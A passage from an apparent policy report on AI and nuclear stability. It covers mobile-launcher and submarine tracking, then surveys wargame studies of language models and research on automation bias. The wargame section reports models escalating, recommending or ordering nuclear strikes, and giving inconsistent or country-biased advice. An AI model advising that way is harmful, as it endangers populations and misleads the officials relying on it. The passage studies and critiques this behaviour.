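The 24-minute row matters because Lieber and Press assumed that a satellite would pass over the roads that often. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that the argument holds only if these passes, together with drones and other aircraft, can track launchers in real time while their crews hide and deceive. With 100 launchers and a 24-minute gap, an attacker would need at least 2,900 warheads to cover the circle each launcher could have reached. But launchers can't drive everywhere, so if software used maps and past movements to rule out nine-tenths of each circle, about 300 warheads would be enough.

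Even with perfect tracking, there is a delay between locating a mobile launcher and hitting it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that someone has to pass the location to the strike forces, and that the strike then takes time to launch and arrive, while the launcher keeps moving. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast may take fifteen minutes. An attacker could partly overcome this delay by sending new positions to a weapon in flight or by keeping armed drones overhead, but either method would have to work deep inside a country that was trying to stop it.

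### Why 97 per cent is not enough

The attacker also has to succeed against nearly every launcher at about the same time, because the survivors will have been warned. Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and the attacker finds each with probability 0.97 and destroys each one it finds with probability 0.97. The chance of destroying any given launcher is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, so about six survive on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is about 0.2 per cent. To have an even chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need both probabilities to be about 0.9965.

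Real arsenals can be larger. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 North Korean launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. At the same odds, about 12 of 200 would survive.

It is doubtful that the program's errors are independent, since camouflage that fools it once will probably fool it again. In the extreme case, the program would find all 100 launchers 97 per cent of the time and none of them the other 3 per cent. The average number of survivors would still be about six, but the attacker would usually face about three and occasionally all 100. The chance of leaving no survivors would rise to about 5 per cent. Shared errors make both complete success and complete failure more likely, and the attacker wouldn't know beforehand which to expect.

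Six surviving launchers might deter an attacker but not reassure their owner, because some crews might never receive the order to fire and some missiles might fail. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a single ICBM but would do far worse against a barrage. An owner who expects only a handful of launchers to survive therefore has more reason to worry about missile defence than one who expects fifty to survive.

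### What launcher crews can do about it

The most detailed estimate of what it would take to track mobile launchers by satellite is an MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (MacDonald 2021). It simulated groups of radar satellites watching for launchers, then modelled attacks on forces like those of real states. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, cost a few hundred billion dollars, and was vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) added that other researchers had tacitly assumed states would operate their launchers badly. In its model, which combined several kinds of sensor, simple changes in how crews operated were enough to keep the missiles safe.

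Many of the available tricks are simple. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, vehicles that look and behave like launchers, and short moves at night or under cloud. Cloud no longer hides a launcher from radar satellites, but decoys still give an attacker more vehicles to follow and perhaps strike. Speed also helps, because after fifteen minutes a launcher driving at 60 km/h can be anywhere in 707 square kilometres, more than twice the area it could reach at 40 km/h.

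The cost estimate is the weaker part of MacDonald's case, because governments and companies launch radar satellites for other purposes and the price of a satellite can fall. The countermeasures are a better reason for confidence, particularly because image-recognition programs do badly in unfamiliar surroundings, as Shaya's tests on vehicles showed. But crews would have to practise the countermeasures before a crisis, and an attacker would adapt to them. A 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society criticised Lieber and Press for predicting that searchers would gain the advantage without comparing the searchers' progress with that of the forces being sought.

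Li, who worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was less confident than MacDonald that the missiles would survive. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li doubted that a radar system then proposed by the United States could keep track of China's DF-31 missiles if China took countermeasures, but concluded that their survival was still not assured because the United States had so many warheads. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor tracking by striking larger areas.

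### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Missile submarines are very quiet, and the ocean is getting noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why better software will not easily solve the problem of finding submarines. A sonar program that searches a large area has to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or noise. At a million decisions an hour, even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce 24 false contacts a day, while the navy might be looking for only ten submarines. Making the program less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more real submarines, a tradeoff that also applies to missile warning.

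Movement makes the search harder, because a submarine can move into an area that the searchers have already covered. Searchers with a perfect sensor who need T days to sweep the whole area once are certain to find a stationary target in that time. In the standard model of a random search for a moving target, the chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/T), which is 63 per cent after T days and 95 per cent after 3T days. With ten submarines to find, the chance of having found them all after 3T days is only about 60 per cent. The searchers would also have to keep following each submarine while they looked for the rest.

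Two recent assessments find that AI will help the search for submarines but not transform it. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) surveyed the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines. Only the use of AI to interpret passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection, and the gains were gradual. An earlier summary of the work, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, rejects the others because quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what currently limits detection, while satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

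Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion for at least the next twenty years, partly because the same technology also helps the submarines. A decoy can be as simple as a recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker, and AI could make it more convincing. American submarines hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines stay nearer home, in waters that their own aircraft, ships and sensors defend. The defender can install and maintain sensors there far more easily than a distant attacker can. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send in, about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985, and in a war it would need them for other work.

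Horowitz thinks real-time tracking is hard for uncrewed underwater vehicles, which might otherwise make up for the shortage of attack submarines, because they are limited in size and power and communicating underwater is difficult. Even in the known narrow waters that British and Chinese submarines have to pass through, deploying enough sensors would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Horowitz (2026) said that China's Transparent Oceans programme and its underwater vehicles showed the ambition to challenge American undersea power, but not yet the capacity.

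Some researchers expect much faster change. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. AI would combine echoes picked up by many ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels. One partial answer, from Stefanick's analysis, is that a submarine can usually hear an active sonar from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine. A dense enough network might leave the submarine nowhere to escape the sonar, but someone would have to build, power and protect that network across a very large area.

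Cold War history is a reason to treat the reassuring forecasts with caution. Cote (2019) argues that American missile submarines were survivable during the Cold War but that Soviet ones were not, particularly from 1960 to the mid-1970s. Lieber and Press report that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Submarines from different navies can thus differ in how easily they are found. Sanchez also judged the AI programs by unclassified research, which might not reveal a breakthrough because a navy would have good reason to hide it.

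Winter-Levy also allows that AI may invent a detection method nobody has thought of. Forecasting twenty years ahead is difficult when the technology changes within months. New software would still need sensors in the water, which take longer to install, but a country that already had a large sensor network could improve it quickly. Its rivals might then be exposed until they found a countermeasure.

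### Actual and feared vulnerability

A careful attacker will assume that an AI tracking program will miss something, while a careful defender will assume that the same program works. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe a report that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have good reason to doubt it, since nobody can rehearse a simultaneous strike on every launcher and submarine. Chinese leaders, however, cannot inspect the program or be sure that it fails.

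These assumptions make a deliberate first strike less likely, but they also encourage the defender to take risks. By the earlier launch calculation, a leader who would lose twenty times as much by launching on a false alarm as by waiting out a real attack should be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is real before launching. If the leader wrongly fears that tracking has cut that ratio from twenty to two, being 67 per cent sure will seem enough.

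There are signs of such fear in Russia. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) reports that Russian analysts are highly alarmed by commercial radar satellites, which can see through cloud and undermine the camouflage and deception that Russian forces rely on. Their concern arises from battlefield intelligence, but mobile nuclear launchers depend on the same methods of hiding. Russian officers may therefore find MacDonald's calculations less reassuring than an American reader does.

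Netting, decoys and irregular movements are therefore useful beyond their effect on the odds of survival, because they can reduce a leader's fear without putting warheads on higher alert or giving more people the authority to fire. A rival that wants to avoid a hasty launch has reason to welcome these measures, even though they make its own surveillance less useful.

### Stopping missiles before they launch

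Some military planners want to disable missiles "left of launch", meaning before launch on a left-to-right timeline. The Atlantic Council's paper, which concerns shorter-range missiles, describes a launch as the last link in a chain of events and argues that every earlier link can be disrupted or destroyed. An attacker might bomb a launcher, jam its communications or hack the computers its crew depends on. This approach has obvious appeal after the failures of 1991, because missiles stopped on the ground don't have to be shot down in flight.

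AI could help detect signs of an upcoming launch. In Space4Peace's *Countering missile threats 'left of launch'*, a manager at the satellite company Vantor describes combining photographs with radar, infrared and laser measurements to explain activity at sites of interest. An analyst could use the result to warn of a missile test, work out how a unit operates or choose when to attack it.

The target state cannot reliably tell whether an attacker is preparing to stop missiles just before launch or to carry out a disarming first strike, because both require knowing where the missiles are, watching them continuously and being ready to act within minutes. North Korea would find this especially difficult because many of its launchers can fire either nuclear or conventional missiles. A campaign meant to stop conventional attacks on South Korea could destroy part of the North's nuclear force, and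 its leaders might act before they knew whether that was intended.

Winter-Levy notes that cyber operations would probably require lasting access to the opponent's systems, and that an opponent who discovered the intruder might respond as if a first strike had begun. The attacker also couldn't test the malware on the real network, so the malware might fail when needed.

There is still a serious argument for left-of-launch operations. A country under missile attack will want to destroy the launchers, and conventional or electronic means may let it do so without using nuclear weapons. The danger is that a state expecting its missiles to be disabled before launch can protect them by reducing checks, granting authority to fire earlier and cutting the time between the order and the launch.

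### An AI that attacks satellites

Lin describes another way AI could lead to nuclear escalation without being part of a nuclear system. A military authorizes an AI program to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that supply tracking and targeting data for conventional weapons. If the satellites also support the opponent's nuclear forces (an example of entanglement), the opponent may see the attack as a strategic threat. The program could cause this escalation even if it identified every satellite correctly and followed its instructions, because the people who wrote the instructions had considered only the satellites' conventional use.

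Lalwani suggests that in a crisis a state could also protect its launchers by blinding or destroying an adversary's satellites, then moving its missiles through the gaps in coverage. The adversary would see launchers leaving their bases while its satellites stopped working, which might look like preparation for a first strike. If an AI program chose when to attack the satellites, all of this could happen before the two governments had spoken.

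Commercial satellites add to the number of possible targets. FPRI reports that Russian military thinkers regard Western networks such as Starlink, Maxar and Planet as legitimate targets because they supply battlefield intelligence. Burdette, a researcher at RAND, contends that American space systems are more resilient than many analysts believe and may be getting more so. If he is right, losing a few satellites would not necessarily blind the United States, and its leaders would have less reason to assume the worst. This is less reassuring if only a few of the satellites support nuclear operations.

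A military could reduce the danger by barring its software from attacking any satellite that serves nuclear forces. But it would need to know which satellites those are, and their owners may prefer to keep that secret.

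## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

There have been few real nuclear crises to test a language model's advice against, so researchers test the models in wargames, where players act out a crisis under set rules. Results vary widely. In 2026 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons almost every time under one set of rules and almost never recommended using them under another.

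### Eight invented countries

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of one language model governed eight invented countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy wrote down its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences before the next day began. The team tested five models, running each ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, one with a recent invasion and one with a recent cyberattack.

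All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. The countries kept arming, although disarming would have helped their political stability and influence abroad. Some runs became much more hostile from one day to the next, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 per cent of its actions in the calm world. The eight countries took nearly 600 actions in each run, which simulated a fortnight, so this rate amounts to an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per run. The world was only relatively calm, because the prompts gave some countries the goal of overturning the international order.

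The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear attacks, and its stated reason for one was "We have it! Let's use it." The finished GPT-4 was less violent, which suggests that a model's restraint comes largely from this later training, although nobody would deploy the earlier version as an adviser.

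Rivera and colleagues guessed that the models had learned to escalate from books and articles on international relations, which cover how conflicts grow more than how they subside. They did not test this. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a newer game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, and they still consider the cause unknown. More capable models haven't clearly solved the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes later tests of 12 models, some built to reason at length before answering, in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices.

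### Models against human experts

Judging whether a model escalates too much requires knowing what people would do in its place. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, on the same wargame. An American carrier group faces a swarm of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the players advise the president on when to use a new AI weapon. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews.

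GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the newer GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Only some of the differences were towards escalation. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon handle targeting. Lamparth and colleagues wrote only that models can be more aggressive than people, though later authors have sometimes summarised the study as finding that they are.

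The models were poor at imitating a team of people. Each model wrote a discussion among six imaginary advisers, who agreed in what the researchers called "farcical harmony". Making the advisers pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly affect their decisions. A staff that used a model to simulate a debate in an enemy's war cabinet would therefore probably miss the most important disagreements.

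Both of these experiments gave the models a menu of actions. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) instead let five models answer the Taiwan scenario in their own words, 20 times per run, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). All five models scored above 0.25, the paper's cautious threshold for a real difference. The threshold is based on two comparison scores, 0.08 for replacing words with synonyms and 0.37 for changing what a text meant.

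The differences persisted when the researchers reduced the randomness in a model's output. Smaller differences remained when they removed the randomness entirely and only reworded the question. This matters because two officers will rarely phrase a question the same way.

The score measures how much two answers differ, but not how dangerous the difference is. In one pair from GPT-4 that scored 0.73, both answers called for taking the crisis to the United Nations. One also called for withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the other called for opening a hotline to Beijing and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against the boats. A president would want to know that the model gave both answers, though neither was a plan to start a war.

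### Payne's crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in longer games. In each game, the players led two invented nuclear powers that resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. In *Shall we play a game?*, a post about the project, Payne (2026) explained that he wanted to know why the models acted as they did as well as what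 they did.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as using nuclear weapons. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat of strategic strikes (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
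|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

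GPT-5.2 escalated to nuclear use and won far more often when a game had a deadline. In games that could run for up to 40 turns, it reached the nuclear-use level 17 per cent of the time and never beat another model. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent. In one of these games, it stayed below that level for 18 turns. Gemini cited that record and predicted another conventional move, but GPT-5.2 then ordered several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

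### What the rules rewarded

The models may have refused to concede simply because the game's rules rewarded it. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so conceding while the opponent held firm gave the opponent territory. A large enough lead won the game. Payne suggests more complicated explanations, that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

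Some of the prompts encouraged escalation. One told each leader that appearing weak would set off a wave of defections among allies. Another warned of an imminent attack and stated that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, in a single game that used this second prompt. The software sometimes replaced a player's nuclear action with a more extreme one, to imitate malfunctions and unauthorised acts. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents caused by these replacements, after it had chosen less extreme actions.

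Press reports did not always make this clear. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs took the accidents, which occurred in 86 per cent of games, to mean that models had chosen actions beyond what their own reasoning supported. The article also quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton, who suspects that models may not understand stakes as people do. He may be right, but these games are a poor test of that because players lose only simulated forces in nuclear strikes, and no real people die.

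Payne anticipated the objection that he had steered the models. He replied that they behaved very differently despite receiving the same prompts, and that each behaved much the same whichever side it played. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't rule out that the prompts affected how far all of them escalated. The best evidence against the objection is that GPT-5.2 kept holding back in the games without deadlines, even as the rules penalized restraint.

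It isn't certain that deadlines made GPT-5.2 more violent, because no scenario was run both with and without one. Some scenarios with deadlines involved a feared first strike or a plot to overthrow the government, which might have had the same effect without a time limit. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a contest over mineral deposits, which also had a deadline.

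The 95 per cent figure is also an upper bound on the share of games with a deliberate nuclear strike. It covers every action scored 450 or more, and two of those are only threats: targeting major cities (850) and giving a final warning before a strategic strike (950). An accident could also turn a threat scored at 350 into a strike scored at 450.

### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses a very large number of single questions instead of the long game. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, worked on the project with the company Scale AI. Scale AI's announcement, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), presents the benchmark as a way to evaluate models before governments use them to inform real decisions. The company has worked on decision software for the US military,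 so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios. Seventy-six concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest are split evenly among arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping another country from acquiring them. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, shuffling the order of the options each time, and collected 380,560 responses.

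In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model, compared with 40 per cent if the options were picked at random. Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

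All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers, and on 11 per cent it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in one run and no escalation in another.

DeepSeek mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt most often. It chose a nuclear option in roughly one answer in five, but that average does not show how far its choices depended on the situation. If it had always chosen a nuclear option on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, it would not have mixed the two on any prompt. If every answer had a one-in-five chance of being nuclear, whatever the prompt, it would have mixed them on about 67 per cent of prompts over five answers each (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵). The real figure was 42 per cent, so its answers depended partly on the situation and partly on chance. An officer who asked once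 could not tell which had produced the answer.

A tool could ask the model the same question several times and show how much the answers vary. But five matching answers from one model would not be five independent opinions. A consistent model is also not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Caution in a crisis also does not carry over to other nuclear questions. Gemini chose not to escalate in 58 per cent of its crisis answers, more than any other model, but it refused to cooperate in 69 per cent of its arms-control answers. Every model advised countries against acquiring nuclear weapons at least 99 per cent of the time.

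Telling a model that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. This added pressure made no significant difference for the other five models.

### Changing the country

The country the model was advising mattered more. In otherwise identical scenarios, models on average chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. France ranked close to Russia, so the split was not simply between the West and its rivals.

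This isn't necessarily a bias, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser would take that into account. In a sample of responses that Jensen and colleagues examined more closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the same tendency could mislead an analyst who used a model to predict what North Korea would do. If the model predicts nuclear threats whatever the circumstances, it will overstate the danger in an ordinary crisis, and a leader who trusts the prediction will be more willing to launch on an ambiguous warning.

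In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) ran a small, informal test on newer models, varying the enemy country. In the scenario, a missile battery is about to kill 1,000 of the player's civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. The strike is not described as nuclear, despite the title. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in 27 of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were Chinese or Iranian, 13 when they were French and none when they were American. It struck in 10 of 12 trials when it played the United States against China, but never when it played China against the United States.

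A blog post with a few dozen trials per case is weak evidence about exact rates, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 27 to none. Military doctrine is also a poor explanation, because the scenario fixes the number of deaths on each side and so leaves little room for doctrine to affect the choice. The result did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same family, and was weaker in Haiku 5.5, so a military that tested one version of a model would have learned little about related versions.

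### The language of the reasoning

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied only the language of the prompt. The model advises a country called Alpha in the last round of a board game against Beta. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and a launch wins the game at once with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win and never mentions civilians or morality. Nine models played three versions of the game in four languages, 30 times each.

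The most revealing version has Alpha already winning comfortably, with no need to launch. These are some of the launch rates.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Touchent emphasises that Japanese prompts made Claude Sonnet and Gemini much more restrained. But French and Portuguese prompts raised Gemini's launch rate from about half the time to every time. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched most of the time in every language.

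A further experiment kept the prompt in English but varied the language in which Claude Sonnet was told to reason. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to write all its analysis in English, and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. This comparison isolates the effect of language well, but the instruction to reason in English also had a large effect of its own. Without any instruction about language, the model launched in only 40 per cent of runs, close to the rate with the Japanese instruction.

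Touchent suspects that Japanese text carries associations with Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Claude's Japanese reasoning did refer more often to moral duty and the loss of life, but only one of the 8,646 answers from all the models mentioned Hiroshima. Claude translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may also have contributed, although the effect appeared in Gemini as well. In the English runs, Claude Sonnet launched once in the 13 cases where it used moral language and 11 times in the 17 where it didn't. The moral reasoning may have prevented launches, or something else may have caused both the reasoning and the restraint.

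### Why the results differ

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Experiment | Task | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached the nuclear-use level in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country for 12 to 20 turns | Reached it in every game |
| Touchent | Advise one move in a game it must win, with no retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
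| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real country | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

Touchent designed a game in which launching was always the winning move. A model that launches there may be following instructions, and the experiment measures how often it will refuse to launch on moral grounds. The results are weak evidence of how the model would advise a government whose enemy could retaliate. The game format also kept the models from declining to answer. When Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several refused to answer, Claude Sonnet most often.

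Long games produce higher rates of nuclear use than single questions partly because they give models more chances to strike. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two players about 32 choices between them. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about the highest rate any model showed on the benchmark, nuclear weapons would be used in about 48 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³²). Repetition could account for a good part of the gap between under 2 per cent on the benchmark and 95 per cent in the games, even if the models were equally cautious in both. In practice the choices in a game aren't independent, because each side reacts to what the other has just done.

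The answer choices offered to models also affect their responses. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation cases and in 14 of 24 arms-control cases, and all 14 of those answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original questions had allowed only cooperation or refusal, so the models' apparent opposition to arms control may be largely due to the lack of a conditional option. Across all subjects, only one of the alternatives the models wrote involved nuclear weapons.

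When a simulation uses real country names, the model draws on its knowledge of their doctrine and history, along with any prejudices it has learned. Invented countries avoid some of this but make the model rely on the researcher's description. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and some of the models' boasts about being unpredictable were written in that role.

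### People, headquarters and newer models

None of these nuclear experiments had people play by the same rules. The game that Lamparth and colleagues gave to experts had no nuclear options. Payne compares his results with the absence of nuclear use since 1945, but real leaders knew their decisions could destroy cities. Officials playing his game to win territory might also have used nuclear weapons freely. Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison because experts disagree so sharply that the comparison would need a large and varied group of them, but they recommend it for future work.

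Simulated crises also have no known correct answers against which to check a model's advice. Some crises may call for a nuclear threat, so a model that never recommended one would not necessarily be giving good advice. Consistency is easier to judge. If a model recommends a nuclear threat on one run and no escalation on the next, in the same scenario, either at least one recommendation is bad or the choice is close enough that the officer should know it is close.

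The researchers tested general-purpose models through commercial services. A military would probably add its own instructions, intelligence reports and planning software, and might retrain the model on its doctrine. Any of these changes could make the model more or less cautious. A headquarters would also have people who could question or ignore a recommendation, whereas in the wargames the model's choice took effect immediately. Measuring how far people correct a machine's advice requires separate experiments on people.

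Even for the models tested, the samples are often small. Claude Sonnet 4 never chose all-out war in its 14 games in Payne's study, but a model with a one-in-five chance of choosing it in each game would still have about a 4 per cent chance of avoiding it in all 14. Anthropic has since moved on to Sonnet 5.5, which may not share the older model's limit.

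## How people respond to automated warnings and threats

Even a reliable program can do harm if officers trust it too much or too little, and catching an unreliable program's mistakes reduces the harm it does. Researchers have measured how readily people accept a machine's advice. They have also studied how people react when an enemy claims a computer will launch nuclear weapons on its own, and how players in a crisis game act when they fear losing control of their nuclear weapons.

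### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Research on automation bias developed around aviation. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied the bias in the 1990s, as computers took over more cockpit tasks. They described people using the machine as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.

Relying on automated warnings can lead to two kinds of error. A pilot who overlooks falling oil pressure because no warning light has come on makes an error of omission. An error of commission occurs when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the computer reports a fire, even though every other instrument looks normal. In a missile-warning centre, an officer could miss an attack because the system did not flag it, or pass on a false alarm despite evidence against it.

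People also reject machines that are right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 instead trusted its system when it was wrong. Telling officers to distrust their computers would therefore prevent some accidents and cause others.

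A more accurate program can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer whose warning program has been right for years has little reason to expect a mistake.

### Advice from a computer or an analyst

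Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds with part of the plane hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

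In most rounds, a team member then offered advice, and the participant could change their answer or keep it. The researchers varied whether this adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, and whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI program, describing it as well tested raised the rate by about 1.7 percentage points, and making the task harder raised it by about 3.5. People who had done better during practice were slightly less likely to change their answers.

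Participants' prior knowledge of AI made more difference. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of switching their answer on an AI program's advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for those with a modest amount and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course meant to make officers careful with AI could make them rely on it more.

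The upper end of that curve is based on few people, though. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale of AI background, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The researchers also did not assign people different amounts of AI experience, so some other trait of experienced people may explain their lower rate.

Switching is also not necessarily a mistake. During practice, with no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five planes, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training.

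### Training as a remedy

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where all students learn about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets were almost twice as likely to switch their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but it mattered little to them whether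 the adviser was human or AI. Neither difference had much effect on the public.

That is close to what a military would want from its officers, but the experiment can't show that training produced it. The academy selects its students, the cadets were at an American institution, and the public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap between the groups matters little because the task of recognising an aircraft has not changed, but beliefs about AI may have. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way. A stronger test would be to train a randomly chosen half of the cadets and compare them with the rest.

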